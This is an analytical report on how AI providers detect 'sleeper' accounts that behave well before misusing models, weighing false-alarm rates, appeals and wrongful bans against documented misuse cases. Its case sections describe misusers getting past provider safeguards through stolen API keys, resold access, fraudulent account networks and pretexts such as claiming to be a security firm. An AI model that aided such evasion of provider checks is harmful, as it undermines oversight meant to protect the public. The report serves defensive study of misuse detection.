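The steps therefore don't have to be taken in order. If an account with access to a specialised hacking model appears to be attacking a hospital, the possible harm justifies immediate suspension on fairly weak evidence. If a travel chatbot's traffic doubles, it is enough to ask the customer why. The choice of step also depends on the likely route to misuse. A provider that suspects a stolen key can suspend the key and call the customer, but if it suspects the customer itself, it may be safer to narrow the customer's access before asking anything.

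A doubtful result can also bring the next review forward. Varas and colleagues note that British inspectors visit inadequate schools every two years and outstanding ones every five. Similarly, a provider that accepted a customer's plausible but unproven explanation could review that customer more often, at random times, for the next six months, and compare the customer's traffic with the explanation.

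Temporary restrictions need a time limit. Without one, a customer with an unresolved alert can lose access indefinitely, like the contractors' employees who could not change jobs. A provider could set a deadline for each restriction, after which a senior reviewer must lift it or record a reason to extend it. Enforcing the deadlines would take staff time, but the provider would also be able to see when it was generating more alerts than its reviewers could handle.

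## False alarms and their cost to honest customers

Graduated responses limit how much each mistaken flag harms a customer. The number of mistaken flags depends on how accurate the provider's checks are and how rare sleeper accounts are, and rarity usually matters more.

### A million accounts and 100 sleepers

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and 100 of them are sleeper accounts whose operators have begun to misuse the model. A check catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. It therefore flags 90 sleeper accounts and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, or 10,089 in all. Its precision is:

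90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

A flag raises the chance that the account is a sleeper from one in 10,000 to about one in 112, which still justifies a closer look. But if the provider closed every flagged account, it would close about 111 honest ones for each sleeper.

Catching more sleepers would barely improve precision, which would be only 1% even if the check caught all 100. Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more. At a rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, the check would flag about 1,000 honest accounts, and its precision would rise to 8%. For half of its flags to be right, the check could flag only about one honest account in 11,000.

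The provider can also use the check on groups of accounts where sleepers are more common. If 20 of the 100 sleepers were among 2,000 accounts approved for security work, the same check would flag 18 of them along with about 20 honest accounts, a precision of 48%. But no provider knows how many sleepers it has. If the million accounts included ten sleepers instead of 100, precision would fall to 0.09%, while the number of flags would barely change.

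### Running the check every week

If the provider runs the check weekly and each week's errors are independent, an honest customer has a 59% chance (0.99^52) of getting through the year without a flag. The other 41%, about 407,000 customers, would get at least one. To keep that share to 1%, the weekly false-positive rate would have to be about 0.02%.

False flags are not independent, because whatever made an honest customer look suspicious is usually still there the next week. A firm that analyses malware, for example, keeps getting flagged for its ordinary work. Suppose half of all false flags fall on the most unusual 1% of customers. About 24% of honest customers would get at least one flag during the year, but the unusual 1% would average 26 flags each.

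Those 26 flags all have the same cause, so together they are little more evidence than one. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists "past or repeat violations" among the factors that decide a penalty. Counting past violations is sensible if a reviewer confirmed them. If a provider also counted unreviewed flags, penalties would rise fastest for the honest customers whose work most resembles misuse.

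One faulty rule can also affect many customers at once. On 5 June 2026 OpenAI wrongly suspended some users and restored their accounts within about three hours, according to a copy of its notice in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). Google had a similar problem with its coding tool, Antigravity. A reply to vrbarros's forum post, *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, mentioned an automated unban for all affected accounts.

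### How often banks' alerts are right

People who work to prevent money laundering often say that 90% to 95% of banks' alerts are "false positives". That means the alerts have a precision of 5% to 10%. The false-positive rate, which is the share of honest customers who are flagged, can be much lower. The check in the first example has a false-positive rate of 1%, yet 99% of its flags are wrong.

The 90% to 95% figure usually appears without a supporting study, and its origin is unclear. The closest support is *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for US banks. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reports that the banks in the survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is about one report for every 25 alerts, or 4%.

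This ratio is only a rough guide to precision. Several alerts about one customer can go into a single report, so more than 4% of alerts may have contributed to one. But a bank may also file a report without believing that the customer is guilty. Baer (2017), who then led a bank trade association, told a House committee that banks had strong incentives to file "defensive" reports, which protect them if a customer turns out to be a criminal. Banks were then filing almost two million reports a year. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million in fiscal year 2024 (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings*, 2025).

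Law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports at the surveyed banks that kept track. If both 4% figures held for all banks, about one alert in 625 would lead to a follow-up. The Bank Policy Institute uses the follow-up figure to argue that much of the reporting is wasted effort. But banks can count only the follow-ups in which investigators contact them. Investigators can also search FinCEN's database without telling the bank, so actual use is probably higher.

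Official figures don't show how often banks' alerts are right. GAO found that law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Banks must file those reports for large cash transactions whether or not anything looks suspicious, so the figure doesn't measure the quality of alerts. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reports that GAO also found FinCEN gets limited data from law enforcement agencies on how they use banks' reports. Without that feedback, banks cannot easily learn which of their alerts were right.

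Preparing a report also takes much longer than generating an alert. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a Bank Policy Institute survey in which each report took an average of 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate. At the $48.95 an hour that FinCEN assumes for a compliance officer, each report would cost about $1,050.

### Customers whom banks stop serving

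When reviews cost more than a customer is worth, a bank may close the account. Regulators call it "de-risking" when banks drop or restrict whole categories of customers instead of judging each one's risk. In a 2018 report, US government auditors estimated that 80% of banks along the border with Mexico had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Many of these closures followed suspicious activity on the account itself, so the figure does not show how often banks were wrong.

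The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking found that the customers who most often lose access to banking are smaller money-transfer companies, charities that work in dangerous countries, and foreign banks that bring in little business. Low profit was a major reason. A small charity that sends money to Syria may need more review than a large exporter but pay the bank far less in fees.

An AI provider could easily end up doing the same. If a two-person security consultancy earns the provider $200 a year in profit but triggers a $50 review every month, closing its account saves money even if every review clears it. The consultancy loses access because it is expensive to check, and the provider may still record the closure as a safety measure.

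### Bans, appeals and reversals at AI providers

Anthropic publishes its ban figures every six months. The table combines the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with the three before it.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | Anthropic, February 2025 |
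| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | Anthropic, August 2025 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | Anthropic, January 2026 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | Anthropic, July 2026 |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either rise. Its detectors may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans, or it may have corrected a few errors that each affected many accounts. The figures do not separate API customers from chat application users, or old accounts from new ones.

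These numbers can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, because Anthropic publishes neither the number of honest accounts it wrongly flagged nor the total number of honest accounts. A reversal count leaves out honest customers who never appealed and those whose appeals Anthropic wrongly rejected. It may also include some misusers who won their appeals with a convincing story.

Users appealed only about 3.5% of the bans in the first half of 2026, so the number of mistaken bans is very uncertain. If every honest customer appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes, or 0.4% of its bans. If the bans that users did not appeal were wrong as often as those they did, it made about 1.2 million. A number closer to the lower estimate seems more plausible, because a paying customer has more reason to appeal than someone who opens throwaway accounts in bulk.

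OpenAI publishes even less. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for data and reports about child safety, but gives no overall number of bans, appeals or reversals. The nearest equivalent is a report required by the EU's Digital Services Act. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, that report covers EU users of ChatGPT and a few other listed products, which do not include the API. The report also counts warnings as suspensions, so it would overstate how many people lost access.

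### The Russian passport complaints

In October 2026, Claude users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had banned them right after they verified their identity with a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes a Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand on a four-year visa and used a paid Claude subscription for work and personal tasks. Claude is available in New Zealand, and Anthropic had charged this user for a subscription two days before the ban. Users in Georgia and Armenia who had Russian documents reported similar problems.

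One user in Georgia published a letter, apparently from Anthropic's security team. It said that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had confirmed the finding, but not which rule the user had broken. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed that the letter is authentic or that nationality alone led to the bans.

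As of late October, Anthropic had not commented on the complaints. Its published policy restricts the countries where people can use Claude, and Russia is not a supported country, but the policy does not mention citizenship. Anthropic's listed reasons for bans after an identity check include "account creation from an unsupported location" but not nationality.

The bans have at least two plausible explanations. Anthropic may have treated a Russian passport as a sign that the user was in Russia. Or it may have asked these users for identification because it already suspected them of connecting from Russia, and then taken the passport as confirmation. A simple rule against passports from unsupported countries seems unlikely, because some people with Chinese passports passed the same check and China is not a supported country either. The posts can't show how common the bans were, because people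 who passed with a Russian passport would have had no reason to complain.

If Anthropic did infer location from passports, it would wrongly flag people who had left Russia. Repeating the check would not correct the mistake, because they would show the same passport each time. These complaints also came from users of the chat application, but a provider could make the same mistake with an API customer, such as a start-up in Tbilisi whose founder has a Russian passport.

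### Honest customers who look suspicious

Security researchers are at particular risk of false alarms because they use the same techniques as attackers. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse", according to ifeng's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). Two days earlier, log4j had published an analysis of the software in their own Samsung television. log4j also lost about $500 in credit. Eleven days after the ban, OpenAI apologised and restored the account, saying it had "incorrectly deactivated" it.

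Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, describes other users who got refusals, warnings or account restrictions that autumn while trying to repair or modify devices they owned. Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote that the company did not prohibit this work and that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". Koebler reports that some of these users are moving to models they can run on their own computers. The provider then loses honest customers and cannot see what anyone does with those models.

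Approval for security work may not protect a customer from a mistaken account closure. In early November 2026, many ChatGPT users reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) reports that one of them claimed to belong to OpenAI's access programme for security specialists. This is a single user's claim, and OpenAI has not said why it closed that user's account.

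Links to other accounts may explain some of the closures. Sina's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) says the closures mainly affected accounts registered in bulk, accounts that shared payment cards or devices, and people who resold API credit. But many users said they had followed the rules and that OpenAI had wrongly linked them to banned accounts. Two honest start-ups that share an office and a contractor could look linked in the same way.

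Biologists, like security researchers, can trigger false alarms because a vaccine laboratory may ask about the same virus as someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous. A cumulative-sum detector can also flag a start-up's rapid growth about every ten days until somebody resets the baseline.

Customers in some countries attract suspicion because of their location or because they use software that hides it. In *None-US Claude users*, Amir6 describes losing access in June 2026 over a suspected breach of Anthropic's supported-country policy. Amir6 had been a customer for more than two years, mostly on Anthropic's most expensive plans. Anthropic refunded the money. The post gives only one side, but it suggests that a long payment record does not protect an honest customer. Providers could not safely offer that protection, because sleeper accounts would get it too.

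### When a whole company loses access

In April 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, a financial technology company, and more than 60 employees lost access to Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's message gave no details of the supposed violation and that the only way to appeal was an online form. Belo got its access back after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive. The story had spread widely by then, so it is unclear whether the appeal or the publicity led to the reversal. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) classifies the case as an AI incident because the mistaken suspension disrupted the company's work.

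Similarly, alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, says in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that about 70 colleagues woke up to suspension emails, each inviting the recipient to appeal personally. They realised only after comparing messages that Anthropic had suspended the whole organisation. Nobody had warned the company's administrators, who were best placed to find out what had happened.

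These employees lost a tool they used at work. If a company has built its product on the API, its own customers lose service too. A start-up that answers patients' questions for 200 clinics would have to explain the failure to all of them, possibly refund them, and might lose some permanently. The provider may have suspended the start-up because of what one clinic's user did, or because someone stole its API key.

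The total cost depends on how many honest customers the provider suspends. Suppose suspension costs an honest customer $2,000 a day, as in the earlier example, and lasts 15 hours, as it did for Belo. Each mistaken suspension would then cost the customer $1,250. If the provider suspended all 9,999 honest accounts flagged in a single run of the check, those customers would lose about $12.5 million in total. If each suspension lasted 11 days, as long as log4j waited, they would lose about $220 million.

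A company can reduce the damage from a false alarm by keeping an account with a second provider, but it has to pay engineers to make its product work with both models and test it again whenever either changes. A security firm may also need separate approval from the second provider, which can take weeks. If the company splits its traffic, each provider sees only part of the company's normal behaviour and has less to compare against in later re-checks.

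### A second signal and a human reviewer

A provider can improve precision by acting only when two checks both flag an account. The table uses the same million accounts, and each check catches 90% of sleepers and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. In the third row, the second check also flags 10% of the honest accounts that the first check wrongly flagged.

| Rule for acting | Sleepers flagged (of 100) | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
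|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two checks with overlapping errors | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Three checks with independent errors | 73 | 1 | 99% |

Requiring a second signal before flagging an account can reduce false alarms, but the benefit depends almost entirely on the two signals making independent errors. Two classifiers that read the same request will probably both flag the same honest malware analyst. A change in the subject of a customer's requests and a login from an unfamiliar device are more likely to have separate innocent causes, though a new employee could produce both. Each additional signal required also means missing some customers who build trust before misusing their accounts. For example, a person who misuses an account under their own name, from their usual office, may never produce the second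 signal.

Human review can add information that software lacks, but it takes a lot of staff time when most flags are false alarms. If each flag took half an hour, one weekly run of the single check would keep about 126 people busy full time. With two independent checks, 181 accounts would remain, which would take about 90 hours to review.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirm 80% of the sleepers that the single check flags and only 5% of the honest accounts it flags, they would approve bans for 72 sleepers and about 500 honest customers, so seven out of eight bans would still be wrong. A provider's statement that a person confirmed each ban therefore doesn't show that most bans are correct.

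People are also not always more accurate than software. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports Meta's claim that its newer software makes 13% fewer errors than its human moderators and detects 10% more violations. But in the first example, the same improvements would still leave about 8,700 honest accounts flagged and raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.1%.

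Because most flags are wrong even after review, a provider has good reason to prefer limits it can easily reverse, such as pausing an increase in access. Warnings are milder still, and Anthropic says it sends them to API customers when violations across a customer's whole account pass certain thresholds. It does not say whether a threshold is a number of violations or a share of requests. If it is a number, a customer with a million users will reach it much sooner than one with a hundred, even if their users behave equally well.

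### Notice, reasons and appeal

Customers banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in to the banned account and filling in a form. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold, its members see this when they log in and can request a review. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal and promises no deadline. Banned users can usually export their data, though Anthropic may restrict this depending on the violation. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service. It says only that it "may notify" customers of its reasons.

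An appeals process works poorly if the provider cannot reopen rejected appeals. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, describes quickly appealing an OpenAI ban and being rejected before OpenAI restored other users it had suspended by mistake. Support said it could not override a final decision. An OpenAI representative replied that this ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialist team had reviewed it manually, so the ban may have been correct. Even so, treating rejections as final would be unfair to anyone who appealed before the provider found its error. A provider could avoid this by automatically reopening rejected appeals whenever it finds a fault in the check that led to the bans.

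False alarms also happen outside AI. Constantin describes a couple who lost the Facebook and Instagram accounts of their English-teaching business, which had nearly a million followers. Meta rejected their appeal after a week and said they could not request another review. In another case, hackers seized a community group's accounts, and Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. An AI provider could make the same mistake by banning the victim of an account takeover, and the victim's appeal would need to go to someone who can check the login records.

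EU law gives users of some services more protection. OpenAI's European report mentions an internal complaints process and out-of-court dispute settlement. But the report does not cover the API, so a business customer may have to rely on its contract.

Fair appeals require notice and reasons, because a customer can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. But the operator of a sleeper account may learn from the reasons which signal exposed it, avoid that signal with the next account, and tell others. Notice before a restriction also gives the operator time to finish the misuse.

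This objection deserves more weight when precision is higher. At 0.9% precision, a provider that hides its reasons withholds them from 90 sleepers and from 9,999 honest customers, who then cannot defend themselves. With two independent checks, secrecy would affect 81 sleepers and 100 honest customers, so the case for it is stronger, especially if the suspected misuse could cause serious harm.

The provider can also explain why it flagged an account without revealing how. It could tell a customer that requests from a particular project in the first week of March appeared to involve attacks on outside systems, but withhold the threshold and which detector flagged them. An honest company could then check whether an employee, a client or a thief had sent the requests. Someone misusing the API would already know what they had sent, and would learn little about the detector.

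When severe harm justifies restricting access before giving notice, the provider could still commit to explaining its reasons within a fixed number of days.

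## Evidence on detecting sleeper accounts

The threat reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft published in 2025 and 2026 do not appear to include a confirmed sleeper account at an AI provider. They also rarely give the facts needed to recognise one, such as how old the account was and how its owner used it before the misuse. The clearest examples of patient trust-building come from other fields. Outsiders exposed most of them, sometimes by chance.

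### The closest known case

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a small Russian team used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, without a human decision. The team created its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but didn't begin the weapons work until mid-May. Anthropic found nine accounts, eight of which did only ordinary freelance work.

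This case resembles a sleeper account because roughly three to six months passed before the misuse began. But Anthropic believes the team were freelancers with a mix of civilian and military jobs, so they may simply have taken on a weapons project in the spring. Anthropic reports no sign that they were waiting for higher limits, fewer refusals or any other privilege, and it does not say what the ninth account did before May. The case fits a change of aims at least as well as a plan to build trust. The team did deceive Anthropic from the start by hiding its location, because Anthropic does not serve customers in Russia.

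Anthropic found the team through its own investigations into suspected weapons development. It does not say how long that took, but the weapons work lasted at most about three and a half months, because the report covers only operations disrupted by the end of August.

### What the threat reports leave out

Most other cases include even less information about the accounts. The table includes some of the better-documented cases from Anthropic's September report and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), and an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025.

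| Case | Age of the account | Conduct before the misuse | What exposed it | How long the misuse lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone software (Anthropic) | About three to six months | Ordinary work on eight of nine accounts | Anthropic's investigation | At most three and a half months |
| Grant application for research on poxviruses, through a reseller (Anthropic) | Created shortly before use | None | Not stated | Days |
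| Political hacking with stolen keys (Anthropic) | Not stated | The key owners' normal use | Not stated | A month |
| Extortion group with a stolen key (Anthropic) | Not stated | The key owner's normal use | Not stated | About three weeks |
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 (Anthropic) | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic's monitoring | Not stated |
| Romance scam by an API customer and several ChatGPT users (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
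| Pro-Russian articles about Africa (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | A lead from Meta | Not stated |

Anthropic's September report has about three dozen case studies, not counting those about the mass copying of its models. Only two, the drone and poxvirus cases, include when the accounts were created. In one of its own cases, OpenAI dates a set of fake Facebook pages to 14 and 15 October 2025 but gives no dates for the ChatGPT accounts used to write for them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) doesn't give the ages of the banned accounts or explain what exposed them.

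The largest published set of cases also omits each account's age and earlier conduct. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored the techniques and risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic must know when each account opened. Publishing the ages would let outsiders see whether the most dangerous accounts tended to be old, and would reveal little about how Anthropic's detectors work.

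Google and Microsoft have published fewer details about accounts. In November 2025, Google described people who got help from its Gemini models by posing as students or players in a hacking competition, but did not say how long they had been customers. The same month, Microsoft described SesameOp, malicious software that used an OpenAI API account to pass hidden commands to infected computers. Microsoft had found it in July while investigating a months-long break-in. OpenAI then disabled the account. It had made only limited API calls, and an account with so little traffic gives a provider almost nothing to compare with a baseline.

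SesameOp is one of several cases that an outsider exposed. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its September report from tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and the other from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes someone who reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address they used to register a ChatGPT account. Outsiders can see the messages and the victims, which an AI provider usually cannot. AI companies also sometimes warn each other about particular misusers, as banks do. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic was about someone in Kenya who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban.

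### Fraudulent, stolen and resold accounts

Many of the accounts in these reports were fraudulent from the start. Most of these were used for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and opened new ones as Anthropic banned the old ones.

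By September, Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The largest, by Alibaba, collected over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. An operator that can replace accounts this easily has little reason to spend months making any of them look trustworthy.

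Individual accounts in such a network can look ordinary. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. Anthropic identified the earlier campaigns through links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and related IP addresses. These cases are good evidence that a provider can find large groups of coordinated accounts, but we can infer little from them about its chances of finding a sleeper account that works alone.

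Some misusers keep accounts for an even shorter time. Russian-speaking malware developers used temporary email addresses for one-off ChatGPT sessions, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*. But distillers have a reason to let accounts age if older accounts are exempt from a restriction that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.1. The restriction blocks a common distillation technique by preventing new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could expose the model's private reasoning.

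Other misusers gain trust with a plausible story instead of a long record. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was testing its clients' defences. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days investigating its extent. Guru and colleagues gave the group their highest possible risk score, although it used about the same number of hacking techniques as many medium-risk accounts. It differed from those accounts in how far it had automated the attack, so a detector that counted suspicious techniques could have ranked it too low.

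A stolen API key lets a thief use the trust its owner has earned. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking political hacker attacked European parties, media organisations and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys. The attacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used another stolen key for about three weeks. Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for using Microsoft customers' exposed credentials to get into AI services and reselling the access. A detector's success rate on account takeovers like these would not carry over to customers who planned the misuse themselves.

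Okta examined two services that resold cheap access to Claude. At least one used free credit from newly opened cloud accounts. Each service had fewer than 1,000 users, which Okta learned only because the operators had left a status page public. Okta mentions "aging accounts to appear legitimate" among the general reasons attackers create fake accounts, but neither service appears to have done this.

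Resale can also give people privileges that customers are supposed to earn by building trust. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell. The platform reached Claude through a service with zero data retention (ZDR), which hid the content of its traffic. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with ZDR. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, but people it would have refused could still get ZDR, one of its most sensitive privileges, without any record of their own.

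These shortcuts probably explain part of why sleeper accounts are scarce. One criminal group seeking access to an unreleased Claude model used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get the model, and all failed. As providers make theft and resale harder, building trust over time may become more attractive.

### Whether misusers had passed entry checks

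*AI Platforms Are Going to Need Receipts* (Kerber, 2026) argues that AI companies need stronger identity checks because the major misuse incidents of the past year "ran on accounts that had already cleared onboarding". The article does not name the incidents, and Kerber works for Socure, which sells such checks.

The claim is true in a weak sense, because every working account has passed whatever its provider required at sign-up, though that may have been very little. One Iranian malware developer used free Claude accounts in 16 single-person organisations. Iranian propagandists verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers. Neither case shows that a misuser passed a serious identity check.

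Stricter entry checks would probably have stopped many of the distillation accounts, which relied on false identities and stolen payment cards. A check that established the drone team's nationality or address might have kept it out. But stricter entry checks would not have prevented the use of stolen keys, because the keys belonged to genuine customers. A determined group may also get past the checks. Anthropic describes criminals who got accounts past identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, then kept the accounts for later use.

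Kerber also argues that providers cannot know what an account will do, so identity checks establish who holds it instead. But knowing who a customer is does not reveal what they intend. If misusers did pass entry checks, that supports monitoring accounts afterwards at least as strongly as it supports stricter checks at the start.

### Patient trust-building in other fields

The best-documented case comes from XZ Utils, a free data-compression tool that most Linux systems include. According to a timeline by the software engineer Russ Cox, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement in October 2021. Jia Tan kept doing useful work, while other accounts, possibly run by the same people, complained that the project's only maintainer was too slow and should accept help. By early 2023, Jia Tan could approve changes and publish new versions. In February 2024, almost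 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have given its owner control of affected computers.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor about five weeks later. He was testing database software when he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the new version, so the damage was small. No monitoring system had flagged Jia Tan, and nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

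An AI provider could not count on an outsider discovering misuse by luck, as Freund did with XZ. Freund could trace the delay because the software ran on his own computer and its code was public, whereas outsiders cannot examine an API customer's requests. The XZ case also suggests that it is too early to conclude that nobody is building trust with AI providers for later misuse. Someone who joined OpenAI's programme for security work when it opened in February 2026, and waited as long as Jia Tan, would not act until the middle of 2028.

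Developers of browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser, can also gain users' trust and then abuse it, because browsers install updates automatically. In December 2025, the security company Koi Security described five extensions with more than 300,000 installations in total. Some dated from 2018 or 2019 and had worked normally for years, and Google had given at least one a badge of approval. In mid-2024, their operators released an update that let them run any code they chose in users' browsers. Koi found this about a year and a half later, and criticised extension stores for reviewing extensions when developers submit them but paying too little attention afterwards.

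It is unclear whether these operators planned the attack from the start. A similar change can follow a sale. The original developer of The Great Suspender, an extension with more than two million users, sold it in June 2020. Users who examined later versions found suspicious code that autumn, and Google removed the extension in February 2021. An ownership check could have flagged the extension months before Google removed it, but such a check would not detect an owner who had planned the misuse from the start.

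In 2017, the researchers Juan Echeverría and Shi Zhou described more than 350,000 Twitter accounts that one operator had apparently created in mid-2013. Each account posted a few quotations from *Star Wars* novels and then went quiet. The researchers found them by chance more than three years later, when they noticed that the locations attached to the posts formed neat rectangles on a map and included points in seas and deserts. The operator's purpose is unclear.

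In a smaller case, an account on X attacked a Chinese dissident for five days in January 2025, then posted nothing until November, when it joined a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI found the account by following a hashtag that a ChatGPT user had mentioned in a report on the campaign. The same user claimed that social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, but nobody outside the campaign knows how many they missed.

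Some people who misuse AI models already build trust on other services. Anthropic banned a company that ran about 1,000 fake X accounts and had software to make each one look genuine for a time before using it. OpenAI found a Chinese team whose work reports included plans for credible, long-lasting social media accounts. These operators know how to wait before misusing an account, so the lack of confirmed sleeper accounts at AI providers is not good evidence that nobody could run one.

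### Studies that measured detection

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci et al., 2017) examined about 1,000 automated Twitter accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome in 2014. The accounts had believable profiles and mostly posted ordinary material, but also repeated the candidate's messages. Human reviewers recognised fewer than 24% of a sample of such accounts, compared with 91% of older, cruder ones. A well-known detector that judged each account separately found only about 21% of the Rome accounts.

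The researchers did much better by comparing accounts with each other. They represented each kind of action, such as a post or a reply, with a letter, so that each account's history became a string of letters. They then looked for groups of accounts whose strings shared unusually long stretches. This method found 97% of the automated accounts, with a precision of 98%. It worked because the same software ran many of those accounts. A sleeper account that its owner operates by hand might match no other account.

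Half of the accounts in that test were automated, which also made the precision higher than it would be in practice. The method wrongly flagged about 1.9% of genuine accounts, so if only one account in 10,000 were automated, its precision would fall from 98% to about 0.5%.

Qiang Cao and colleagues (2012) tested a detection method on real accounts, in their natural proportions, at Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. They ranked accounts by how well their friendships connected them to people known to be genuine, because fake accounts can easily befriend each other but fewer real people accept them. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts Tuenti inspected after user complaints. This is strong evidence that the method chose accounts well. But the study could not fully measure recall, the share of all fake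 accounts that the method found, because nobody checked every higher-ranked account. An operator who slowly made real friends would have been among those higher-ranked accounts.

Tuğrulcan Elmas and colleagues studied something closer to a sleeper account in *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (2023). They found more than 100,000 accounts whose owners may have changed the name and purpose but kept the followers. The change was more likely to follow a period of inactivity and the deletion of old posts. They could detect it partly because an outside archive had kept earlier versions of the profiles. An AI provider would need its own long-term summaries to make a similar comparison. A list of possible cases does not show how many were deceptive or how many others the method missed.

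None of these studies measured how well API customers who behave well for months and then misuse a model can be detected. Brown and colleagues came closer, but they tested simulated users, who may behave differently from real sleeper account operators.

### The bias from counting only caught accounts

Researchers usually identify bad accounts from earlier detections, complaints or bans. Accounts that nobody caught are either missing from the data or counted as honest customers. The same problem affects lenders' estimates of synthetic identities, but it is worse for sleeper accounts because their operators try to look honest.

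Suppose a provider has 100 sleeper accounts. Sixty send a surge of requests when the misuse begins, and the other 40 send only a few. The provider's existing checks have caught 45 of the first group and two of the second. The provider then builds a new detector that finds 95% of the accounts that surge but none of the quieter ones. In a test on the 47 known cases, the detector finds about 43, so its recall appears to be 91%, but it would find only 57 of all 100 sleeper accounts.

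The bias can also make a detector look worse than it is. If the new detector flagged a sleeper account that the provider had never caught, the test would count this as a false alarm. A careful reviewer might discover the mistake, but only by finding enough evidence in an account that looked honest the first time.

Published cases have gone through further selection. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts, a tiny fraction of those Anthropic banned in that period, because Anthropic had enough detail about them. Anthropic also describes the cases in its September report as notable and new rather than typical. Such cases can show what misusers are able to do, but not how common each kind of misuse is.

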